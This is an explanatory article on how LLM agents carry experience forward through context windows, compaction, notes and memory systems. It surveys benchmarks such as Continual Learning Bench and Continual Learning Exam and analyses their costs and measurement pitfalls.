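In Feature World, the model picks up objects one at a time to find out what earns a reward. The rule may be a single feature, such as blue, or a combination, such as blue and cube. If a blue toy earns nothing, a good player next tries something that is neither blue nor a toy. Once a red box earns a reward, the player changes one feature at a time. The step limit was the most that an optimal player would need. With single-feature rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 found a rewarding object as often, or nearly as often, as the optimal player. Combinations were harder for most models, though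 Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to the optimum.

Alchemy requires the model to learn over a longer period. The player dips stones into potions, which may change the stones' size, colour or shape, then drops the stones into a cauldron to score their value. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and what each stone is worth. The chemistry stays the same for ten trials, with new stones and potions in each, so experiments in early trials can help the player in later ones.

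With the full history in context and no hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini beat a simple strategy of random dipping, but none of the four models improved significantly over the ten trials. Gemini apparently worked out enough in the first trial to do well from the start. The researchers then had each model write a summary after every trial and, in later trials, showed it this summary instead of the raw record. Average scores rose for all four models, and all but o4-mini now improved significantly over the trials.

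Each summary drew on the previous summary and the latest trial, much as the formula computes b′ from b and the latest observation. But a written summary can lose the uncertainty that a belief state preserves. In one run, Gemini recorded in its first summary that the pink potion appeared to have no effect and that the only test had been on a small purple stone. By the fifth trial, it wrote without qualification that pink has no effect. Pink and turquoise always have opposite effects, and turquoise makes small stones large, so pink should make large stones small. A test on a small stone could not have revealed this. If the summary had preserved the doubt, Gemini would still have had a reason to try pink on a large stone.

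Telling the models Alchemy's general rules, for example that potions come in opposite pairs, raised scores more than summaries did. For most models, summaries added almost nothing once the rules were in the prompt. The researchers infer that summarising helped the models extract similar rules from their own experience. Summarising also gave the models extra time to think, and the study did not separate the effect of that extra time from the effect of a shorter context.

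In a harder version, the chemistry changed without notice after the tenth of twenty trials. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered fully when the prompt included summaries and some of the rules, but their performance collapsed when it included neither. ChatGPT-4o had learned the first chemistry well but did no better than random dipping after the change.

The contrast between the two games supports the study's interpretation that the main difficulty was integrating knowledge over time. However, Alchemy also has more complicated rules, which may explain part of the difference.

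Results from 2026 suggest that newer models still have this difficulty. In another task by Asawa and colleagues, an agent reads a series of medical studies and estimates survival for 36 groups of patients. Some groups depend on variables that the current study did not measure, so the agent has to use earlier studies. By the fifteenth study, one agent had seen the relevant variables, but it dismissed 28 of the groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate. None of the twelve systems learned to combine the studies properly. Results on *ContinualSkillBench*, which has sequences of 100 linked subtasks in five domains, are more encouraging. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, though how much varied widely between models and domains.

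Regular summaries have not helped on every task, however. On the radio task, GPT-5.4 did much worse with notes than with its whole history, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well either way (36.0 and 36.6). What the model has to remember probably matters. A few rules cover most of what a player needs to know about Alchemy, and they fit easily into a summary. The radio task requires the exact frequency and width of every channel, including those that have been silent for so long that they no longer seem worth writing down.

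## Why has a longer context window not solved the problem?

A year of an agent's work is more than a thousand times longer than the largest available context windows, which have hardly grown since mid-2025. The agent therefore can't keep its whole history in context and has to guess which radio channel or crash report will matter later.

### The cost of comparing everything

In full attention, the model compares each token's query with the key of every earlier token, so the millionth token takes about a million comparisons. Reading n tokens takes roughly n²/2 comparisons in each attention head of each layer. Doubling the text therefore quadruples the number of comparisons, and going from a million tokens to a billion multiplies it by a million.

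The growth in attention computation is hard to notice with short prompts, because the model also multiplies every token by its weights, which takes the same amount of work at every position. In a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and 64 query heads of size 128, attention doesn't require more computation than the weights until about 53,000 tokens into the text.

Memory is a more immediate obstacle. The key-value cache takes up

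bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Take 80 layers, 8 key-value heads (several query heads usually share one), a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token then needs 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens need 328 GB, and a billion need 328 TB.

Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the million-token cache would fill four chips and the billion-token cache would fill 4,096. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at $3.85 an hour, so just holding the larger cache would cost about $16,000 an hour.

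The model also has to read through the cache for every token it writes. Belcak and colleagues found that increasing the window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied the cost of serving each generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next, all open-weight models. Some commercial prices reflect this. OpenAI doubles the price of input and charges one and a half times as much for output once a prompt to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens.

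With a million-token window, the cost of rereading the context is bearable. Rereading 900,000 cached tokens costs $1.80 at OpenAI's rates and $0.18 at the rate in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. An agent that takes a thousand steps with a nearly full window would therefore spend $1,800 or $180 on rereading.

### Cheaper kinds of attention

Many models now use full attention in only some of their layers. In the others, each token attends only to a sliding window of w tokens, which cuts the work for n tokens from the order of n² to n × w, as the primer *Gemma 4* explains. Google's Gemma 4 12B has 48 layers, and according to ApX, a site that lists model specifications, five-sixths of them use a sliding window of 1,024 tokens. With 8 key-value heads of size 256 in each layer, full attention throughout would need a 103 GB cache for 262,144 tokens, while the mixed design needs about 17.5 GB. But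 the cache for the eight full-attention layers still grows with every token, and a new token can attend directly to distant text only through those layers.

Recurrent layers go further by carrying a state of fixed size, so the memory and compute they need per token don't grow with the text. Three out of four layers in Qwen 3.6 27B are of this type. However, they can't guarantee exact recall, because a fixed state loses information once the text contains more than it can hold, like the agent with room for ten bits about a hundred signs. Training some of a model's weights as it reads has the same limitation. Designers usually keep some full-attention layers for exact lookups, and the cache of those layers still grows with the text.

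Cache compression keeps an entry for every token but makes it smaller. One method stores each number in one byte instead of two, which halves the cache. Another, DeepSeek's latent attention, stores a shorter list of numbers from which the model reconstructs the keys and values. Both methods lose some precision. Sparse attention first does a quick pass to select the earlier tokens that look relevant, then does the full comparison only with those. This saves computation but usually not memory, since any token might be relevant to a later query. If the first pass misses the crucial line, the model can't use it.

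As long as some layers keep an entry for every token, these methods only reduce memory use by some factor. In the 80-layer example, a billion tokens would still need 3.3 TB after a hundredfold reduction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in July 2025 that a billion-token window was economically implausible without a new architecture, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). Some designs keep memory use constant as the context grows, but Belcak and colleagues note that no popular model relies on them entirely.

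### A year of work

A context window might need to hold more than a billion tokens to cover a year of an agent's work. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of an agent that uses 500,000 tokens per task and completes ten tasks a day, which comes to 1.8 billion tokens a year. These figures are illustrative, but a model that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces a similar total, 1.6 billion a year, not counting anything it reads.

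The leading models in late 2026 all have context windows of about the same size. Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, according to AI Toolbox, which is about the same as GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Among open-weight models, GLM 5.2 also takes a million tokens, while Kimi K2.6 takes 256,000. A million-token window would hold two of the essay's tasks, or a fifth of a day's work.

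In mid-2025, Google's *Gemini models* already listed an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other developers have since matched that figure, but none of the leading three has gone far beyond it.

### How much of the window works

A model may accept a million tokens without being able to use them all. In 2024, RULER tested models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens and found that only half still did well at that length. NoLiMa, published in 2025, removed wording shared by the question and the relevant passage, so models could no longer find the passage by matching words. Most of the models it tested lost over half of their short-text score by 32,000 tokens. In July 2025, the database company Chroma popularised the term "context rot" for the fall in accuracy as the input grows, even if the task gets no harder.

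Frontier models have since improved so much that their RULER scores barely differ, as *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) notes. Today's tests use longer texts and require models to do more than find a sentence.

The broadest study, *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave 26 models 6,438 problems, most of them at set lengths between 8,000 and a million tokens. The problems cover eight abilities, including retrieval, counting and combining items, multi-step reasoning, and understanding code. For each ability tested at several lengths, the researchers averaged the scores over the whole range, weighting each stretch by its length. Raising the top of the range from 128,000 tokens to a million cut the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost the most, 60.5%.

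Part of that average loss comes from truncation rather than context rot. When a text was too long for a model's window, the researchers cut out the middle, so the model lost points for material it never received. This probably affected GPT-5.2, which has a 400,000-token window and whose retrieval score fell from 88 to 47. Truncation can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a million-token window, fell from 85 to 50. The lower scores are averages over the whole range, which implies that Gemini averaged only about 45 between 128,000 and a million tokens. The retrieval test was demanding because the model had to reproduce the reply to one of eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation. Gemini scored 98 over the full range at learning a task from examples in the context, where missing a few examples does little harm.

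GraphWalks, one of the tests that Huang and colleagues adapted, separates simple lookups from longer chains of reasoning. The prompt lists the links in a large network. In the easier version, the model names every node that links to a given one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on this version at a million tokens, according to Agentpedia. In the harder version, the model follows links outward from a starting point. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1 over the same range.

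Performance depends on the difficulty of the question as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on texts of 128,000 tokens, but that performance "uniformly crashes" as the questions get harder. All the models in these tests are older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, which may well do better. Still, it makes little sense to quote one usable length for a model across all tasks. An agent with a million tokens of logs could probably find a particular error message, but it would be less reliable at noticing that forty scattered runs failed for the same reason.

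### Compaction, step by step

When a session becomes too long for the context window, the usual remedy is compaction. The agent that tunes a training script, for example, might need it after hours of work, when its context is nearly full.

1. The harness notices that the remaining space has fallen below a threshold. Many harnesses set this well short of the limit, to stay ahead of context rot, according to *Slipstream* (2026).
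2. It adds an instruction to the context, asking the model to write down whatever it will need to continue.
3. The model writes a summary, for instance that large batches crashed, the learning rate is settled and the next idea is longer inputs.
4. The harness discards the old context and starts a new one with the task and the summary. In the version that *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, it also copies over the latest few turns word for word.
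5. The agent carries on until the context fills up again. As *RECAP* (2026) points out, the next summary then covers the previous summary as well as the new work.

A detail from the first hour has to survive every later compaction of the context into a summary. If it has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 36% chance of surviving twenty. An agent that processed 1.8 billion tokens a year and compacted every 800,000 would do so about 2,300 times. Even at 99.9% per compaction, a detail would have only about a 10% chance of lasting the year. These figures assume that each compaction is independent, so they understate the survival of facts the model recognises as important, which it will copy each time. The losses are mainly details that didn't yet seem to matter.

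Belcak and colleagues give an example in which an agent is certain to lose information. The agent uses a tool that reports coin tosses, and its summaries have a fixed maximum length. The record of tosses eventually outgrows the summary, and from then on the agent will fail when asked about some of the tosses. Longer summaries have drawbacks too. According to the instructions for writing summarisation rules in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), the agent rereads the summary at every later step, and a bloated summary brings on the next compaction sooner. The instructions recommend copying exactly any value that a later command will need, and replacing a list with the result derived from it as soon as the agent has that result.

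Summaries can also add errors. If the model records a guess as a finding, later summaries will repeat it, as happened with Gemini and the pink potion. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes checking each entry before it enters the agent's memory and deleting any that came from neither the environment nor earlier memory. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that the length and content of summaries became less stable as contexts got longer, and that aggressive summarising can force coding agents to rediscover what they had just worked out.

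Developers can train models to summarise better, but credit assignment is again a problem because a reward at the end of a task gives little indication of which summary helped.

### Does compaction do any harm in practice?

Belcak and colleagues argue that keeping more history in the context window mostly doesn't improve an agent's performance. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks that require many actions, and compacted the context at limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points. Each model lost more than two points in at most 5 of 22 settings. In the most extreme version, the agent took a single action, updated its summary and started again with a fresh context.

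| Model and benchmark | Full history (%) | Best compaction setting (%) | One action per context (%) | Median longest context with full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 | 32,000 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2 | 52.8 | 51.8 | 27,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4 | 88.8 | 82.4 | 18,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 84.3 | 17,000 |

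An agent can fix software while remembering only a summary between actions, which is remarkable. But the typical task on these two benchmarks was short enough to fit into a small window anyway, as the last column shows. The agent can also reread its edits in the files. No task required a lesson from hundreds of earlier tasks, so the results are little evidence of how well an agent could build on a year of its own work.

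*EdgeBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks, allowing up to twelve hours for each, with a context window of either 200,000 or one million tokens. Both versions could save the same kinds of files and notes outside the context. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and still 4.4 points ahead after twelve. On these long tasks, saved files and notes did not fully replace the extra context.

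### Querying a text through code

Instead of summarising a long text, a harness can leave it outside the context and let the model search it. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The model receives the question but not the text, and writes code to print the beginning of the text, search it for a phrase or cut it into chunks. It can also write its own question about any chunk, send both to a language model, and use the answer in its next piece of code.

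Suppose an agent has to find the largest batch size that ever ran without crashing, and its logs contain fifty million tokens. It might search for every line that sets the batch size, use separate model calls to check the surrounding text for how each run ended, and take the largest value that succeeded. No single call has to read more than a few thousand tokens.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, used recursively, beat the larger GPT-5 on difficult long-text benchmarks at a lower cost per query. According to a reader's summary of the research under *Prosaic Continual Learning*, recursive use helped even when the text would have fitted into the context window. With GPT-5, the median cost stayed about the same, though a minority of queries cost much more and runs took several times as long. Qwen3-Coder-480B used the method poorly, and its costs and running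 times rose.

Belcak and colleagues got similar results with ordinary command-line tools. On seven long-document benchmarks, letting the model read selectively instead of putting the whole document in its context changed scores by −0.4 to +40 points. Some documents were longer than Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, which presumably explains part of the largest gains.

Selective reading works well when the agent knows from the question what to look for. The coin-toss agent can recover any toss from a saved log because it knows the number of the toss. An agent that doesn't know what to look for may have to read everything, and one pass over 1.8 billion tokens would cost about $14,600 at the input price of Claude Fable 5.2. Looking for unexpected connections is harder still. The year's record contains about 18,000 chunks of 100,000 tokens, which form 167 million pairs. Comparing every pair would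 bring back the quadratic growth in computation that selective reading was supposed to avoid.

### Could notes and long contexts be enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the optimistic case that a model's own notes could replace weight updates for most practical purposes, even if nobody finds a good way to update weights in use. After each task, the model would write about 1,000 tokens of short memories, which stay in its context from then on, and detailed documentation, which stays on disk until needed. With half of a million-token window set aside for memories, ten tasks a day would fill the space in 50 days. The essay assumes that by then a better model will be available to take over the notes and compress them.

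The proposal also includes a way to train the skill. One copy of a model would do a task and write notes, and other copies would then use the notes on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated tasks. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. The proposal doesn't include a test of this method, but the method would give more direct feedback on the notes than a single reward at the end of a long task.

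As with the hundred signs, choosing which five-hundredth of a task to keep in context is harder than finding room for it. A year at that rate would produce 3.65 million tokens of memories, about seven times the space available, but 1,000 tokens per task is the author's worst case. At 1,000 tokens a day, the same space would last well over a year.

For much ordinary work, short memories backed by documentation are probably good enough. A company's preferences, the layout of its code and the commands that failed last time are easy to write down and look up. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" on long tasks and improves its output by using its own notes. The evidence that notes are enough is weaker when the useful information is spread across many small observations that make sense only together. *EdgeBench* found that the larger window helped even when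 the model had files, and GPT-5.4 did better on the radio task with the whole history than with notes. Half a million tokens of memories would also fall in the range where Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval dropped sharply, although well-edited notes should be easier to use than eight near-identical requests.

Patel has a more basic objection, similar to Byrnes's point about notebooks. He compares today's models to a series of children who each try to play the saxophone once and leave notes for the next, and argues that none of them will become a musician. The essay answers that notes only have to supply information, while gains in general ability can come with the next model. Whether that is enough for research depends on how much of a researcher's progress can be written down.

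## How well do notes, retrieval and skill libraries carry experience forward?

A written lesson helps a later session only if four steps go well. On Monday, the agent that tunes a training script has to decide what to write about the crash. The harness then has to store the note and keep it intact as other notes accumulate. On Tuesday, the note has to come back into the context at the right time, and the model has to apply it correctly.

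Each step can fail. The agent might write "large batches crash" and leave out that the crash came while the script was testing the half-trained model. A later tidy-up might merge the note with another and lose the batch size. When the agent plans to try longer inputs, a search for notes on input length might miss one about batches. An agent that does read the note might decide it doesn't apply, or might avoid large batches forever, even on a bigger machine. If each of these four steps works nine times in ten, independently, the agent will apply a lesson correctly about two times in three.

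### Four designs

Mem0, from 2025, retrieves memories by similarity. After each piece of work, a model extracts facts from the record and compares them with the facts already stored, then adds, revises or deletes entries. To find relevant entries later, a separate embedding model turns the new request and each stored entry into lists of numbers, q and m. The harness retrieves the entries that score highest on a measure such as

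sim(q, m) = q · m / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The score is high when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, which tends to happen when the two texts share a subject. Retrieving texts by score lets the store grow far beyond the context window. But the score can miss a record of a crash with a large batch when the system is planning for longer inputs, because the two are connected through the machine's memory, which neither text may mention.

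MemGPT, from 2023, lets the model manage its own memory. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that it treats the context window like a computer's main memory, and the model calls functions to move text in and out of external storage. MemGPT is no longer current, but letting models manage their own memory has become common. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that agents in Claude Cowork and Codex can choose which experience to keep and reuse, within workflows set by the developers.

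ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) keeps a playbook of short, scored pieces of advice. It edits a few entries at a time, because rewriting the whole document after every task can gradually erase its detail. The model gets the same playbook whatever the task, so useful entries reach it without a search, but it also gets advice meant for other kinds of work.

Voyager, another system from 2023, had GPT-4 play Minecraft and save working programs as skills. Later programs could call earlier ones, so the library became more capable as it grew. For the training script, a skill might measure the free memory before each run and calculate the largest safe batch. Running saved code leaves less room for misreading than following written advice, but a faulty skill will reliably repeat its error.

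### Six tasks with something to learn

Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, is the most detailed comparison of such methods. Each of its six tasks is a series of related problems that share a hidden structure, which the agent can discover in early problems and use in later ones. The structure is specific to the task, so a model can't know it from training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

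| Task | Problems | What the agent can learn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist | Overlap with the true channels |
| Bug fixing | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the code is and how to test it | Steps saved, if the fix works |
| Medical studies | 20 studies | How patients' traits affect survival | Improvement over using the study's average |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Table layout and units | Queries saved, if the answer is right |
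| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategies of three types of opponent | Average winnings |
| Sales forecasting | 12 sets of forecasts | Growth rates and the effect of price | Closeness to actual sales |

Since the scores have different units, Asawa and colleagues convert each gain into a share of what the system could still have gained:

ĝ = (r̄_stateful − r̄_stateless) / (r_max − r̄_stateless)

Here r̄ is the average reward with or without memory, and r_max is the highest average reward the task allows. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.1 out of 40 on the database questions with memory and 8.2 without. It gained 13.9 of a possible 31.8 points, or 43.6%. A system's overall gain is the plain average of its six percentages.

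The simplest method, keeping the whole history in the context, gained the most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% this way, for about $30 across all six tasks. ACE with GPT-5.4 gained 8.6% and was the most expensive system at $63. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-5.4 with its whole history in the context gained 20.1% for $18.

Even the highest average depends heavily on one task, sales. Applying the formula to the separate task totals gives Sonnet a gain of 71% on sales, 23% to 25% each on radio, bugs and the database, 7% on the medical studies and 3% on poker. Without sales, its average would be about 16%.

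The same calculation for GPT-5.4 shows how much the best form of memory depends on the task:

| Gain with GPT-5.4 (%) | Whole history | Mem0 | Model's own notes | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 57 | 42 | 53 | 13 |
| Radio monitoring | 38 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Database questions | 24 | 36 | 19 | 7 |
| Bug fixing | 7 | 27 | 6 | 18 |
| Poker | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical studies | −2 | −3 | −48 | 13 |
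| Average | 20 | 20 | 8 | 9 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems, but with GPT-5.4 it only tied with Mem0. The low average gain for the model's own notes is also less informative than it looks, because it comes largely from a −48% result on the medical studies. The researchers measured each gain against a baseline without memory, which they ran only once for each system and task. On the medical studies, GPT-5.4's baseline totals ranged from 0.38 with ACE to 1.38 with the notes system, although neither run used memory. If the notes system's baseline had been as low as ACE's, its gain on this task would have been 3%, and its overall gain would have doubled to 16%. The published error margins don't include this variation. On the public leaderboard, the system's overall gain is 15.6% rather than 7.8%.

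Gain also has to be read alongside the score, because a system can improve a lot with memory and still perform badly. On the medical studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes had the highest gain of all twelve systems but the lowest score. It had performed even worse without memory.

The benchmark has no entry like Voyager, but the sales task comes close to testing a library of code. Its workspace persists between forecasts, so an agent can save programs, data and fitted statistical models. Every system that Asawa and colleagues ran with plain history or the model's own notes gained most on this task. Saved code may be part of the reason, but the task also returns a score after every forecast, which the medical task never does.

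### Lessons that outlive their usefulness

Conditions in each task change in stages. In poker, for instance, the agent plays a run of hands against one type of opponent and then meets another. Asawa and colleagues use these changes to split the gain into two parts:

ĝ = ĝ_stability + ĝ_plasticity

Stability is the part earned on the first problem of each stage, when the agent can draw only on earlier stages. Plasticity is the part earned on the remaining problems, once the agent has some experience of the current stage. If B is the set of first problems and f_B is their share of all problems, then

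ĝ_stability = f_B · (r̄_B,stateful − r̄_B,stateless) / (r_max − r̄_stateless)

Plasticity is calculated with the same formula, with the other problems in place of B. An agent that learns each opponent's behavior quickly but starts from nothing every time will have high plasticity and no stability.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes had the most stable gains, but it adapted less well to new information. Whole-history systems and Claude Code adapted best. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its whole history had almost no stability, so what they learned helped mainly until conditions changed. These estimates rest on few observations. Only five of the 120 poker hands open a stage, and memory cannot help on the first hand.

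Poker also has the clearest case of notes doing harm. Over the 120 hands, Sonnet won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) without memory, 340 with its whole history, and only 115 with notes. It probably kept following advice it had written for an earlier opponent. The first opponent calls every bet, so bluffing is pointless. A later one folds too often, so an agent that has written "never bluff" will miss profitable bluffs. The whole history contained the same hands and didn't reduce winnings, which suggests that the harm came from turning those hands into rules.

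The database task tests whether an agent can revise a belief that used to be true. Besides the outdated price column, the change after question 20 adds a status column filled in for only 70% of rows, blanks 30% of one set of timestamps, and replaces a table but keeps an obsolete copy. On this task, Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early conclusions despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

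Most memory systems make this worse because they never check whether a stored lesson helped. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from sorting. An agent sorts 3, 7 and 4 in descending order and writes "put larger numbers first". The next problem requires ascending order, so the lesson misleads it. The agent then writes a second lesson, "put smaller numbers first", but the first one remains in the store and can mislead it again.

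In their system, ReHarness, a revising agent reviews a lesson after each use, along with the record it came from and the result of applying it. In the example, the agent changes the lesson to "larger first only if descending". New content must come from the original record, which prevents the agent from simply copying the latest answer into the lesson.

ReHarness works from past records, so it may not detect that the world has changed until a lesson has failed. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) tries to catch such changes earlier by giving the agent that maintains the notes read-only access to the environment. The agent can then query the database to check whether a note about it still holds.

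### Newer models

Xiao and colleagues also ran newer models on the benchmark's six tasks. Their overall gains, in per cent, were:

| Form of memory | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReHarness | 21.7 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Whole history | 19.1 | 29.9 | 23.4 |
| Five most similar past records, unedited | 16.5 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| Mem0 | 10.3 | 22.0 | 9.2 |
| ReasoningBank (lessons from successes and failures) | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
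| ACE | 4.2 | 8.8 | 3.6 |

With the whole history, GPT-5.5 gained about ten points more than GPT-5.4 had in the original study, but Claude Opus 4.8 did no better than Opus 4.7 (19.5%). The two studies used different settings, so small differences mean little. Even so, ACE remained near the bottom with all three models.

ReHarness was only slightly ahead of plain history here, but it used about a third as many tokens. Its advantage was larger on MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks such as planning trips and shopping online, where Opus 4.8 gained 30.5% with ReHarness and 8.2% with its whole history. Plain history is therefore strong on Continual Learning Bench but not on every benchmark. *Measure Learning at Steady State* also argues that history can't remain the best method over long periods, because every addition increases the computation needed for later problems.

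History also works less well when an agent does several kinds of work in turn. Philip and colleagues shuffled the benchmark's 301 problems together with 97 customer-service conversations at a bank, without labels to show which problems belonged together. They report average rewards on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| Memory | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.178 |
| One shared history | 0.168 | 0.169 |
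| Separate histories, chosen by a router | 0.387 | 0.340 |
| Separate memories of different kinds, chosen by a router | 0.464 | 0.401 |

The router is a language model that reads each new problem and short descriptions of the existing groups of past work, then picks a group or starts a new one. One shared history did not help Opus 5, while separate histories nearly doubled its reward. The shared history may have done worse because irrelevant material distracted the models, but it was also missing some useful experience because it dropped its oldest messages whenever the context window filled.

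In the last row, the router could also choose the kind of memory, including statistical models that track quantities such as sales growth or the position of a radio channel. This choice helped further and cost 65% to 72% less than a shared history. The advantage may shrink on unfamiliar tasks, because Philip and colleagues selected these kinds of memory while developing their system on the same six tasks.

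### Why completion rates don't measure learning

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, covers a much wider range of professional work. More than fifty experts wrote its 120 tasks, which have five levels each. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor core. It first finds out which later bug fixes matter to the team, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts and tests the fixes, gets the result through a security review and finally writes a notice for customers. Each level after the first draws on earlier ones.

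An agent has to pass one level to unlock the next, and it passes only if its work meets every requirement on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. All the models are frozen, but the harness keeps notes and skills from task to task.

The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, cleared 42.2% of levels when it could submit its work once. With feedback on a failed submission and a second try, it cleared 47.7% and finished 28 of the 120 tasks. With a second try, the median pass rate across all 17 systems was 62.5% on the first level, but the median system completed all five levels in only 8.3% of tasks.

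These figures measure how much work the systems can do, not how much they learn. Suppose system A clears 48% of levels with its notes and would clear 47% without them, while system B clears 25% with notes and 10% without. A performs better, but B has learned far more. The exam reports only the scores with notes. The exam's paper acknowledges that isolating retained knowledge would take a matching run in which the harness is reset before every task. Even that would capture only learning between tasks. Measuring learning within a task would require resetting the notes before each level while keeping the files from earlier levels.

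Comparing one submission with two doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of an extra chance, because the second run adds both. With two tries, the median chance of passing the next level rose from 55% after the first level to 80% after the fourth. This rise doesn't establish that the agent improved with experience, because only tasks it had managed so far reached the later levels.

This effect can be strong. Suppose an agent never learns anything, and passes each level 90% of the time on half the tasks and 40% of the time on the other half. It will pass 65% of first levels but 88% of the fifth levels it reaches, because almost all the tasks it does poorly on will have dropped out by then.

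The grading adds some uncertainty. In a sample of 60 submissions, the automatic grader matched human judgments on 96.9% of checklist items, which leaves about 23 disagreements. A single disagreement can decide whether a submission passes, although many of them probably fell on submissions that would have failed anyway.

The exam does show that the harness matters. With two tries, the same six models cleared an average of 28.2% of levels in one harness, Hermes-Agent, and 16.8% in another, OpenClaw. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to memory, since Hermes-Agent also used nearly twice as many tokens. *SCLATE* (2026), which introduces a system for testing agents over simulated days and weeks, adds that models differ widely in how they use the same harness and memory. A result for one combination of model, harness and memory may therefore not apply to another.

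A stateless comparison is not enough by itself either, because even a perfect memory won't help if the tasks in a sequence have nothing in common. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore design sequences of tasks in coding, online research and reasoning about language, where later tasks combine things the agent could have learned earlier. They found that these controlled sequences distinguish between memory designs better than haphazard ones do. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same approach to successive machine-learning research projects.

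### Meeting each task only once

Benchmarks often let an agent retry a task, but an agent at work may get only one attempt. It can't send a client two versions of an email to see which works better. In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) studied agents that see each task once and have to learn from the whole sequence.

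Hu began with ACE, in which one part of the system does the work and another edits the playbook. He gave the editing part its own memory so it could learn from experience how to write better advice. In terms of the update rule, this was an attempt to improve U itself. One version also had the benefit of repeated attempts at tasks beforehand.

Neither version reliably beat the corresponding ordinary form of ACE on AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks resemble one another and use the same software. With a smaller model, the version with the extra memory produced a much longer playbook and did worse. The playbook's unchecked growth may have caused this, but it could also be a symptom of another problem.

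On Toolathlon, which has harder and more varied tasks, even ordinary ACE showed no consistent advantage over agents that learned nothing. To find out why, Hu used an automated procedure to examine 74 tasks that the agents often failed. It found problems with the benchmark in all 74 and mistakes by the agent in only 35. Because he selected tasks with many failures, this doesn't mean that most of Toolathlon is faulty. But an agent that fails because of a broken test may write a lesson about a mistake it never made. The first of the four steps then goes wrong however capable the model is, because the score is wrong.

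### Which step fails most often?

Systems probably fail most often at using a lesson correctly, and almost as often at writing it down. None of these studies counts failures at each step, but some compare setups that differ in little more than one step.

Experiments by Xiao and colleagues help to separate the effect of rewriting experience from the effect of retrieval. On Continual Learning Bench, their three models gained an average of 24.1% when given the whole history. Retrieving only the five most similar records reduced the gain by about three points, to 20.8%. With the same retrieval method, the models gained 13.8% from Mem0's extracted facts and 5.9% from ReasoningBank's lessons. Rewriting the experience thus reduced the gain by a further 7 to 15 points, although five short entries also contain much less text than five full records.

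Retrieval matters more when the work includes different kinds of tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, sorting past work into separate histories raised the average reward by 0.22, while allowing other kinds of memory added only 0.08. These studies contain little evidence that storage is a major problem. The main sign of one is Hu's overgrown playbook, and its contents may have been poor from the start.

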